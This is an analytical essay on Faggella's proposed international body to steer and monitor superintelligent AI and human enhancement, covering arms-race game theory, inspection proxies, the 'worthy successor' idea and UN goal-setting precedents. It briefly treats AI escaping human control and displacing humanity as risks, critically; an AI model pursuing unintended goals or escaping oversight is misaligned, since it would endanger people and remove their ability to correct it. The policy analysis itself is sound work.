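# Global steering and transparency committees for superintelligent AI and human enhancement

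## The proposal and the terms it uses

Governments already use international bodies to monitor dangerous technology, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Several writers have called for something similar for artificial intelligence. Daniel Faggella, founder of the market research company Emerj, has proposed a body with an unusually wide remit, covering both AI that outthinks people and people whose minds technology has made more capable. Its first task would be steering, in which states agree which futures to move toward or away from and direct research accordingly. Its second would be transparency, which means seeing what states and companies are building and detecting breaches of the rules.

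No government has set up such a body. Two essays sketch the proposal but leave open most details of how it would work.

### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. No developer has shown such a system. Glenn (2026) places it last of three forms of AI, after narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. He defines early AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence across diverse cognitive tasks. Faggella moves between "AGI", "strong AI", "super-powerful AI" and "superintelligence" without defining any of them. The choice of term would matter in a treaty, because a rule that applies from human level upward takes effect much earlier than a rule about superintelligence.

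Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is superintelligent. *AI*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, cites experts who think AI could be more significant than both the industrial revolution and the development of agriculture. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the closest current candidate, but it is too early to say whether their effects will be that large.

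Human enhancement is the use of drugs, devices or genetic methods to raise human abilities above the normal range, rather than to treat illness. Erden and Brey (2022) define it similarly and give the example of a prosthetic limb that outperforms a biological one. A more familiar example is a cyclist who injects erythropoietin, a hormone doctors prescribe for anaemia, to race with more red blood cells. The patient and the cyclist take the same substance, so a rule about enhancement has to depend on who takes it and why.

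Cognitive enhancement is human enhancement aimed at memory, attention, reasoning or other mental abilities. One existing technique is transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak electric current through the scalp. *The Promise and Peril of Emerging Technology for Brain Enhancement* (LaGrandeur, 2024) discusses it alongside brain-computer interfaces and prosthetic memory as a technology for both therapy and enhancement. Companies sell stimulation headsets to healthy buyers, though the evidence that they help is mixed. Faggella envisions much stronger enhancement through neural interfaces that drastically alter what people can think and feel. This is still a forecast, though Policy Horizons Canada (2025), the Canadian government's foresight office, considers it possible that healthy people will choose brain implants for enhancement or entertainment as the devices improve.

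### The two essays

Faggella published both essays in "AI Power", an Emerj series for executives and policymakers. *An Intro to AI Power* promised a study of incentives, meaning what governments, companies and regulators stand to gain from AI and how they are likely to pursue it. The proposal follows from that interest in incentives. *The International Governance of AI* argues that humanity has to decide what it should turn itself into, and then how to get there without a violent contest between states. The companion piece, *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, uses the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as the model for a list of much longer-range goals, which Faggella calls "North Star" goals.

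The essays date from the second half of 2019 at the earliest. The governance essay mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019, and both essays appear to come after a piece in the Emerj archive written with 2020 still ahead. At the time, Faggella expected super-powerful AI and human cognitive enhancement to become viable at about the same time, around 2040 to 2060, which would give a new body decades to debate them. By 2023 The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, thought AGI could arrive in less than ten years and wanted international rules in place before it did. If that forecast is closer to the truth and enhancement arrives when Faggella expected, the new body would have to deal with AI long before enhancement.

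In Emerj's *AI Ethics at War*, the piece about the year 2020, Faggella suspects that lasting cooperation will involve "a global steering and transparency committee". He mentions this single committee in passing. He wants it to discern which paths humanity would like to take with AI and cognitive enhancement, and how to arrive peacefully, but he does not mention inspection there. The word "committee" does not appear in the governance essay, where he writes of a "governance structure", a "group" and a "task force", or in the goals essay, where he writes of a "unified council of nations". The division into a steering committee and a transparency committee is therefore an interpretation of his two tasks, though a natural one, since choosing goals is political work and detecting breaches is largely technical.

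### Steering

Steering begins with what Faggella calls a living "map", a set of scenarios for the future of intelligence, some preferable and some not, that the body would draw up and keep revising. The body would also draw up a plan for safe and beneficial development, which he wants both national leaders and the general public to support. The map has no final destination. In the goals essay, he compares the scenarios to constellations that humanity can steer by, and he asks only that "most (or many)" humans roughly agree that a given scenario is "probably beneficial" or "probably detrimental". He does not choose between "most" and "many", which are very different thresholds.

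He does give examples of what might go on the map:

- People spend most of their time in virtual reality, connected to brain-computer interfaces that make them both happier and more productive.
- Superintelligent AI does most of the economic work, and people turn to art, charity and relationships.
- A conscious superintelligence spreads through the galaxy and converts whole planets into computing hardware.
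- Governments ban brain augmentation everywhere and limit AI, so that present-day humans remain the most advanced intelligence on Earth for as long as possible.
- Some nations ban augmentation and others promote it, and the species splits into an enhanced group with tremendous power and everyone else.

Faggella does not sort these scenarios into preferred and rejected ones. He remarks that the galactic scenario may be among the best outcomes for a utilitarian, provided the machine is blissful enough, though many governments would presumably reject it most strongly. He also warns that even the attractive scenarios could go very wrong.

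Faggella is sympathetic to a transition beyond humanity. He has since become known for the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity, one of the subjects of the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), and the governance essay rests partly on the premise that every species either dies out or evolves into something else. A government that rejects this premise could still use the map, because a ban on augmentation is one of the options. It would have more trouble with the question Faggella wants to use the map to answer, what a good transition looks like, because it would first have to decide whether there should be a transition at all.

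In the goals essay, steering also means that the body would bring the world's research into line with the map. Faggella expects this to reduce duplicated work, keep all countries better informed about AI and neurotechnology (technology that reads or alters brain activity), and guide the most dangerous research toward ends that the international community considers beneficial. This would take much more power than making the map. A conference of diplomats can publish a list of scenarios, but a body that tells laboratories which experiments to run or stop needs money or legal authority over them.

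### Transparency

For the transparency task, Faggella wants a "living set of standards" on the lawful development and use of AI and enhancement technology, which the body would revise as the technology changes. A global task force would enforce openness, and detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and foolhardy development. He expects the rules to be vastly more complex than those against the spread of nuclear weapons. He does not explain what a state would stockpile. The word suits computer chips better than software, which anyone with access can easily copy.

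The link between the two tasks is clearest in the goals essay. If a council of nations decides that humanity should explore certain brain augmentations and leave others alone for now because they are unsafe, somebody has to check that companies and countries comply, since the decision would otherwise only be advice. Faggella finds partial precedents in US licences for chemicals and components, nuclear monitoring and the chemical weapons agreements, but he thinks AI and neurotechnology will need an entirely new level of governance.

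Inspectors cannot read all the code in the world, so the Emerj essay proposes monitoring proxies, which are observable signs of an activity that nobody can observe directly. Faggella leaves the choice of proxies to others. A very large purchase of chips could be a proxy for AI, and a clinical trial of an implant in healthy volunteers could be one for enhancement. The feasibility of the transparency task depends mostly on whether any proxy is reliable enough, which is an empirical question.

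### Five steps from distant values to present policy

To fill in the map, Faggella proposes a procedure that starts in the far future and works back to the present. Planners call this backcasting. The steps are:

1. Determine ultimate goals and values, in the form of desirable but very distant futures.
2. Identify preferable and non-preferable scenarios for the long term, say 100 to 200 years ahead.
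3. Do the same for the shorter term, say 20 to 60 years ahead.
4. Determine which policies, norms between states and norms for technology the world needs now in order to reach the nearer scenarios.
5. Determine what individuals, nations and organisations should each do to shape the scenarios in step 3.

He adds that the real process would be more complicated and need constant adjustment. He gives no worked example, but one can be built from his scenario of a divided species. At step 1, states might agree that nobody should need an implant to take part in society. At step 2, they would reject a world two centuries from now in which enhanced people rule the rest. At step 3, they would reject the path that leads there, in which some countries promote augmentation by 2060 and others forbid it. At step 4, they might agree on a common rule about which implants clinics may offer to healthy customers.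 At step 5, governments would license the clinics, and manufacturers would have to report their trials.

This order may reveal agreement that present disputes conceal. Two governments that disagree about implants today might both dislike the divided species, and could bargain from there. But the procedure begins with the hardest part, because states differ most over values. Faggella himself calls it "literally impossible" to make everyone adopt a single moral good, and he wants all parties to admit that no universal right answer about values exists. Taken strictly, these remarks mean that the procedure cannot get past step 1. It can do so only on a looser reading, in which states with different values look for scenarios that they can all accept, or all reject, for their own reasons. The modest wording of the goals essay, which describes scenarios as "probably beneficial", fits that reading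 better than the first step does.

A separate weakness of steps 2 and 3 is that they require some idea of where a technology leads over decades or centuries, and Faggella says that forecasting the risks and opportunities of powerful new technologies is "essentially impossible". Constant revision helps a little, but it cannot undo a step that has already released something dangerous.

### What Faggella concedes

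Faggella lists many of the objections himself. He writes that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", and so is agreement on how to regulate them. He also writes that united governance may not come about without a war, and that a war with modern weapons might end humanity. In the goals essay, he adds that a unified approach is likely, but by no means certain, to produce better outcomes than a disjointed one.

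Faggella also worries that technology will develop faster than a bureaucracy can respond, and that a global bureaucracy will be slower than a national one. This is a common concern. The Future of Life Institute introduces its episode with much the same remark. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats the danger of a slow and brittle institution as a main argument against a single central body, and weighs it against gains in efficiency and political power. Faggella's design is especially vulnerable to delay because he wants public support for the map and continual revision of the rules, and both take time.

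On monitoring, he grants that AI is "just code" and refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which governments would have little hope of controlling nuclear bombs if anyone could make one from sand and a microwave oven. He thinks tracing and understanding the code on every computer on the internet may be unreasonable, and computers off the network are even harder to monitor. The analogy is fair if a small group can build the most capable systems on ordinary machines, but it fails if those systems need enormous data centres.

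To prepare for cooperation, Faggella recommends open communication across borders, real-time machine translation, student exchanges and more democracy, though he acknowledges that the last may reflect Western bias. He expects democracies to fight less and cooperate more. But he names China as one of the two main competitors, and a body that had to wait for China to become a democracy would probably be formed too late. His more practical suggestion is to assume selfishness, as he does when he predicts an arms race, and to find an order that brings broad benefits while hedging against selfish motives. He does not say what that order would offer each state.

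In the goals essay, Faggella calls the whole plan "unreasonably optimistic" and defends it by recalling that many people thought the United Nations was impossible. But in *AI Ethics at War*, published on Emerj, he writes that the United Nations would not have come into being without millions of deaths in war. This weakens the example, because the new body is supposed to prevent such deaths. Faggella has since continued the discussion in "AGI Governance", an interview series on his podcast, The Trajectory. The second episode, *Mike Brown*, links to the governance essay.

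### The parts of such a body

The essays contain no voting rule, no budget and no penalty for cheating. A working body would need at least:

- a procedure for agreeing on shared goals and revising them;
- rules on membership and voting, for which Faggella offers only a forecast of how strong and weak states would bargain;
- a means of directing research toward the goals;
- a way to monitor AI development without reading all the code;
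- a way to monitor human enhancement, including the use of medical products by healthy people;
- a response to violations;
- a route to its founding that the leading states, now chiefly the United States and China, would accept.

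## Why an arms race is expected, and why AI and enhancement are joined

Faggella bases his proposal on the premises that AI and cognitive enhancement will both become feasible and that people, and therefore states, act from self-interest. He adds that emerging technologies lead to arms races by default, and that a war fought with these two could end humanity. He concludes that only a deliberate global effort is likely to prevent open conflict. Some of these premises are stronger than others, and the step from self-interest to an arms race is weaker than it first appears.

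### When the technologies might arrive

Faggella's dates of 2040 to 2060 for super-powerful AI still match a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this survey but adds that the expected dates have since moved earlier quickly. Many people now expect human-level AI within a decade, and a few say it already exists. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems, which could shorten the wait further, so super-powerful AI may arrive before 2040.

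AI might also bring strong cognitive enhancement sooner. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate that continued scaling would probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. The two technologies could therefore still arrive close together, but AI would come first and would partly determine when enhancement arrives.

### Does self-interest lead to a race?

Faggella starts from psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interest. He expects a race mainly between the United States and China, with weaker states trying to regulate them. Philosophers dispute psychological egoism, but his argument requires only the milder claim that governments put their own security first. Even a selfish government would race only if it gained more by racing than by holding back.

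Suppose that two states can each hold back or race, and that each scores the outcomes by how much it likes them.

| | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone racer wins safely | 3 each | 1 each | 4 | 0 |
| A lone racer's system is unsafe | 3 each | 1 each | 2 | 0 |

If a state that races alone wins safely, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust cannot solve the problem, because even a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back gains by racing.

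If a lone racer's system is unsafe, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 2. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because holding back alone is still worth 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Each state needs assurance that its rival will hold back. If the chance of that is *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. Punishment matters less here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a penalty has to cancel the gain from cheating.

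Advocates of racing usually describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a lead of months might become permanent and breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. Hunter Ash, who also opposes a treaty, adds that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes both arguments and rejects them.

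*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the argument that states face a prisoner's dilemma. It models each state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses ground if the rival does not. The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that hits the racing state itself, so it in effect assumes the prisoner's dilemma.

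Once a model includes such a disaster, the result depends on the values chosen. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The country that finishes first receives *A* and the other *B*. Both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and a trust dilemma if it is above 2.

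Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime. By the same logic, restraint gets harder as AGI approaches, so the shortening forecasts weaken the prospects for a treaty.

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the question to a single threshold, the probability of disaster above which a lone racer would expect to do worse than by holding back. If holding back counts as zero and disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, it is 50%, which is roughly the figure Ash has in mind.

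In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust dilemma, using the same assumptions that motivate states to race. If superintelligence would overpower any army, then losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, and a rival might attack before the work was finished. They also show why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers either outcome ruinous, it will build. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if they were imperfect.

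Whether states race depends partly on how bad their leaders think a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once each state judges catastrophe to be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause even while its rival raced only if that ratio were above about 8.9. Between those figures, the outcome depends on trust. If one state is well ahead, the leader may want to pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking.

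These thresholds need some caution because a state that pauses in the model can still win, with perfect safety, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to a ban. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the general result does not rest on this paper alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could create conditions for cooperation.

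Selfishness alone does not make a race inevitable, because much depends on how dangerous leaders believe the technology to be. Faggella worries mainly about war between states and hardly discusses AI escaping human control, yet that second danger is the best reason to think the international body he proposes could work.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk teams will take when they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not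 care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the published formulas, for a case in which capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
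| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster, and friendlier relations between them lower it. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader adopts only as much safety as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3, and therefore a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to reduce safety.

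There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. If capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

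This is awkward for a transparency committee, which might tell each state exactly how close its rival is. But the model concerns knowledge of capability, whereas states in a trust dilemma need to know whether the other side is keeping its promise. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Ideally the committee would report compliance and keep each state's progress confidential, but that may be difficult in practice because a count of a state's chips is evidence of both its compliance and its progress.

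People in a laboratory race also react to their position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

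Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make them more careful. A player's general taste for risk did not predict behaviour either. In later exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The effect of position was statistically fragile, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the pattern suggests that a global body should worry about the state in second place, which is also the one more likely to gamble in the models.

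### War, and talk of a race

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race: a rival may overtake, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology. War is central to Faggella's case, but the evidence that a race would cause one is mixed. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to strike first. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues think a race could turn into fighting through, for example, a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

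Faggella lists autonomous weapons, engineered diseases and nuclear strikes among the possible causes of extinction. Nuclear war is already possible without advanced AI, so the question is whether AI makes it more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles, because the defender can use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker cannot rehearse. If he is right, even a large lead in AI would not bring the "unassailable relative power" that Faggella thinks states will seek, and states would have less reason to race. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of a disarming strike could still provoke an attack.

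Talk of a race can also help create one, because in a trust dilemma a state races when it expects its rival to race. Rendall and colleagues report that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the claim that it is racing is promoted almost entirely by people and companies linked to the United States. Technology companies have an interest in making this claim because it helps them argue against regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. But if China comes to believe that the United States is racing, it may feel that it has to race too.

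The criticism also applies to Faggella, who calls the race part of the "state of nature" and presents a choice to unite or fight in his essay's title. He means it as a warning, but a body that opened its founding document by declaring a race inevitable would give each government a reason to start one. Keeping quiet about the race would not be enough, because companies and governments compete over AI whatever anyone calls it.

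The last step in his argument is that only deliberate coordination can prevent conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) partly supports this. In role-playing games about AI competition, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. However, games reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them, and coordination doesn't have to take the form of a global body. A state can also take useful steps on its own. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing AI safety methods. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States build resilience against AI-enabled threats without trying to win the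 race or slow it. These measures reduce the damage from a race but do less to assure either side that the other has stopped.

### One body for two technologies

Faggella treats AI and enhancement together because he sees both as routes to minds more capable than any today. Either could also change who holds power, since a state with far better AI or a far more capable population might outthink its rivals. A treaty on only one of the technologies would leave states free to pursue the other.

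Some people also propose enhancement as an answer to AI. Elon Musk, for example, has presented the brain implants made by his company, Neuralink, as a way for humans to keep pace with machines. A government that accepted limits on either AI or implants might turn more to the other. It is hard to say how much effort would shift. Engineers who train language models cannot easily switch to brain surgery, although AI does help with brain research. But a body that regulated AI without monitoring enhancement could miss an enhancement race that its own rules had started.

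The arguments against a joint body are mostly practical. Developers can release a new AI model within months, while an implant needs surgical trials and years of follow-up, and a genetic change takes a generation to show its full effect. The most advanced AI comes from a few companies with huge data centres. Katzke and Futerman expect rival states to be able to observe these data centres from outside. Enhancement could come from drug companies, device makers and ordinary clinics, and its results would be harder to observe because they are inside people's bodies.

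That last difference also raises a question of rights, because a limit on enhancement restricts what adults may do with their own bodies, whereas a limit on training runs restricts what a company does with its computers. Enforcing a limit on enhancement could mean reading medical records or examining people, some of whom will need the same implant to treat an illness. Many people would reasonably refuse to allow inspectors in a hospital even if they would accept them in a data centre.

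The arms-race argument also fits enhancement less well. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals can keep up with gradual gains. Enhancement would probably spread gradually, person by person. A harmful implant would also mostly hurt the state that adopted it. In the RAND model, racing is attractive to a country whose rival is already racing because the shared disaster threatens both countries anyway. If the harm fell only on the country that raced, each country would race if it accepted the side effects and hold back if it feared them, whatever its rival did. Assurance that the rival was holding back would then change little. An exception would be an enhancement whose dangers crossed borders, such as one that produced a small group able to dominate everyone else.

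So the case for a joint remit is fairly good for steering but poor for transparency. One forum could discuss what mix of human and machine minds states would accept, while separate inspectorates, with different legal powers, inspected data centres and clinics. The AI part should be able to start without the enhancement part. If negotiators had to settle who may alter their own brain before agreeing on rules for AI, superintelligent AI would probably be built before they finished.

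### Must humanity have a successor?

The joint remit rests on a more controversial idea. Faggella starts from the premise that species die out or evolve. He adds that technology speeds up this process, and that people can slow or guide it but not stop it. He therefore calls for humanity to choose what comes next.

Humans may well have very different descendants in a million years, but that is no reason to build a replacement in this century. An outcome is not good just because it is inevitable; few people, for example, regard the certainty of death as a reason to die sooner.

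Faggella also argues on moral grounds that humans matter because of their rich consciousness and their ability to understand and create, and that the arrival of beings with much greater understanding would be the most morally consequential event on Earth. But nobody knows whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious. Another common view is that people's moral worth doesn't depend on how capable they are, so no benefit to a superior mind could justify replacing people who never agreed to it. Many religious people would object on other grounds, as would anyone who wants human grandchildren. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk the end of mankind.

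In Faggella's defence, refusing to discuss a successor will not prevent one. A company that builds superintelligence carelessly might create one by accident, and a body that had never considered the question would be unprepared. This is a good reason to discuss the question but not to assume the answer, because it supports a ban on building successors at least as well as a plan for a good one.

The premise also weakens the case for the treaty. Restraint is stable in the two-state example because an unsafe victory is worth only 2. Someone who would be content for a capable AI to displace humanity has less to fear from losing control, so racing alone becomes more valuable to them, perhaps worth more than 3. Faggella allows that ungoverned development, and the conflict it causes, might produce an AI better able to survive and populate the galaxy, but few governments would find that reassuring.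 The argument for avoiding a race requires only that states want their own people to survive, and far more governments could sign a founding document that assumed nothing more.

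## How shared goals would be set

In the goals essay on Emerj, Faggella takes the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as his model because people who cannot agree on a utopia can often agree on what a better world would look like. He recognizes that the comparison fails where the existing goals mostly aim to relieve suffering, which few governments oppose. Goals for superintelligence or brain implants would commit states to drastic change, with no clear standard for what counts as better. He doesn't insist that the UN run the process, but its experience is the best available test of whether governments can agree on a long list of aims and of what happens once they do.

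### How the UN reached 17 goals

At a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, governments agreed to write a small set of goals that would be easy to communicate. They gave the job to a working group with 30 seats, which 70 countries shared, mostly in pairs and threes. Iran, Japan and Nepal held one seat together. Japan's delegate said at the end that the three did not coordinate their policies.

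The group spent its first eleven months studying the issues before negotiating. Its co-chairs, Macharia Kamau of Kenya and Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary, held eight sessions in which delegates discussed more than 58 issues and heard from 80 experts. IISD's *13th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014) describes this period as an extraordinary exercise in collective learning. More than a million people also contributed through online polls and comments, although *Assessing the Impact of Global Goals* notes that the process still excluded many groups.

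The list then took shape over five months in 2014.

| Date | Headings | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | 19 focus areas | none yet |
| Early April | 19 focus areas | over 300 proposed |
| Early May | 16 focus areas | about 150 |
| 2 June | 17 goals | 212 |
| 19 July | 17 goals | 169 |

After each round, the co-chairs wrote a new draft themselves instead of letting delegates negotiate every word. Argentina repeatedly asked when the negotiations would begin, but IISD credits the method with keeping the discussion on what governments disagreed about. By March 2014, about 80% of the proposals seemed to have broad support, especially those left over from the UN's earlier Millennium Development Goals. The remaining 20% included the question of who would pay.

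Delegates did not resolve every dispute. Small groups on peaceful societies and on reproductive rights both failed to reach consensus. The last read-through finished at 3:45 a.m. on a Saturday, and later that day delegates spent nearly three hours explaining what they disliked. Russia did not accept the text, and Nigeria and Iran objected to the target on reproductive rights. With about 20 speakers still waiting, Kamau asked the group to forward the proposal, and the group agreed by acclamation, without a vote. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open Working Group of the General Assembly* (2014), many governments, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and the United States, then sent explanations or reservations in writing.

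In September 2014, the General Assembly made the proposal the main basis for the final goals, as the UN announced in *General Assembly adopts resolution on SDGs report* (2014). All 193 member states adopted the goals in 2015.

Governments could accept a text they disliked because it did not bind them. Kamau told delegates that no wording would be precise enough to satisfy every country, but that the goals were a development framework without legal force. The final United Nations text calls the targets "aspirational and global" and lets each government set national targets based on its circumstances. Governments are also mainly responsible for reviewing their own progress.

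Faggella's body could use the same bargain for its map of futures, but not for the rules based on that map. A limit on AI training, for example, would not reassure rival governments if each could adjust it to suit its national priorities.

### What the goals have changed

A 2022 review of more than 3,000 studies, by 61 scholars, found that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals had changed how people talk about development more than they had changed laws, policies or institutions. Governments cite the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented reviews of their progress at the UN. But there was little sign that governments had shifted funding toward the goals, and they tended to pursue the ones that matched what they already wanted. Paraguay, for example, adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the goals existed and never merged the two.

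It is hard to tell which changes the goals caused. Many of the underlying studies credited them with any matching change after 2015, which probably exaggerates their influence. This makes the weak result more discouraging.

Later research reached similar conclusions. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?* summarises an EU-backed project that ran until the end of 2024 and included a network analysis of 276 international organisations. The project found that many organisations invoke the goals to justify their existing mandates, and that public commitment rarely leads to deep reform. Some of the same researchers worked on the 2022 review, so the findings are not fully independent. Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, say that the goals are in "a serious crisis", but that the UN, the EU and many countries still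 use them in policy.

Of the 139 Sustainable Development Goal targets with trend data, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are advancing too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level, according to the latest official figures in the United Nations' *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026). Using a stricter measure, the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network, projects in *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) that the world will meet only 16% of the targets by 2030.

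These figures are weak evidence of what the goals contributed. New HIV infections fell by 30% between 2015 and 2024, for instance, but large treatment programmes were running long before 2015. There is a stronger case that the goals improved data collection. A decade ago, data existed for only half of the indicators used to track them, and now it exists for nearly all. A body for AI and enhancement would also need agreed measures, and a list of goals would give states a reason to collect the data.

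The goals also lost a major supporter in March 2025, when the Trump administration announced that the United States "rejects and denounces" them, as Newsday reported. In its statement, which SDSN quotes, the administration objected to "soft global governance" that is inconsistent with US sovereignty. That July, 154 countries voted for a declaration reaffirming the goals, and two, Israel and the United States, voted against it (United Nations, 2025).

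Other countries can continue to build schools and wells without American agreement, but they could not steer superintelligence without it, because the United States is one of the two leading states. The body would therefore need goals that survive a change of government in Washington. Unanimous adoption did not achieve that for the development goals, even though they required very little.

### Why a vote on futures can fail

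The futures Faggella describes are often incompatible, so at some point the body would have to rank them. Governments cannot, for example, ban brain augmentation everywhere and also offer it to most of their citizens. The UN never had to choose between clean water and better schools, because a country can pursue both.

Suppose there are three options: a cap on both technologies (A), enhancement first (B) and AI first (C). Three blocs of equal size rank them as follows.

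| Bloc | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | A | B | C |
| Pro-enhancement | B | C | A |
| Pro-AI | C | A | B |

All three rankings are reasonable. If the cautious bloc cannot have a cap, it would rather improve people than build machines that outthink them. The pro-enhancement bloc wants more capable minds of some kind, so it likes the cap least. The pro-AI bloc wants the benefits of AI but would accept a cap to avoid a divided species.

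The cautious and pro-AI blocs prefer A to B, the cautious and pro-enhancement blocs prefer B to C, and the pro-enhancement and pro-AI blocs prefer C to A. Every option therefore loses to another by two blocs to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

If the chair puts the options to the vote in pairs, the result depends on the order.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
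| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. The co-chairs of the UN working group had similar power because they wrote every draft.

Blocs also have a reason to misstate their views. If the chair starts with A against B, the cautious bloc can foresee that voting for A, its favourite, will lead to a win for C, its worst outcome. It does better to vote for B, which would then beat C.

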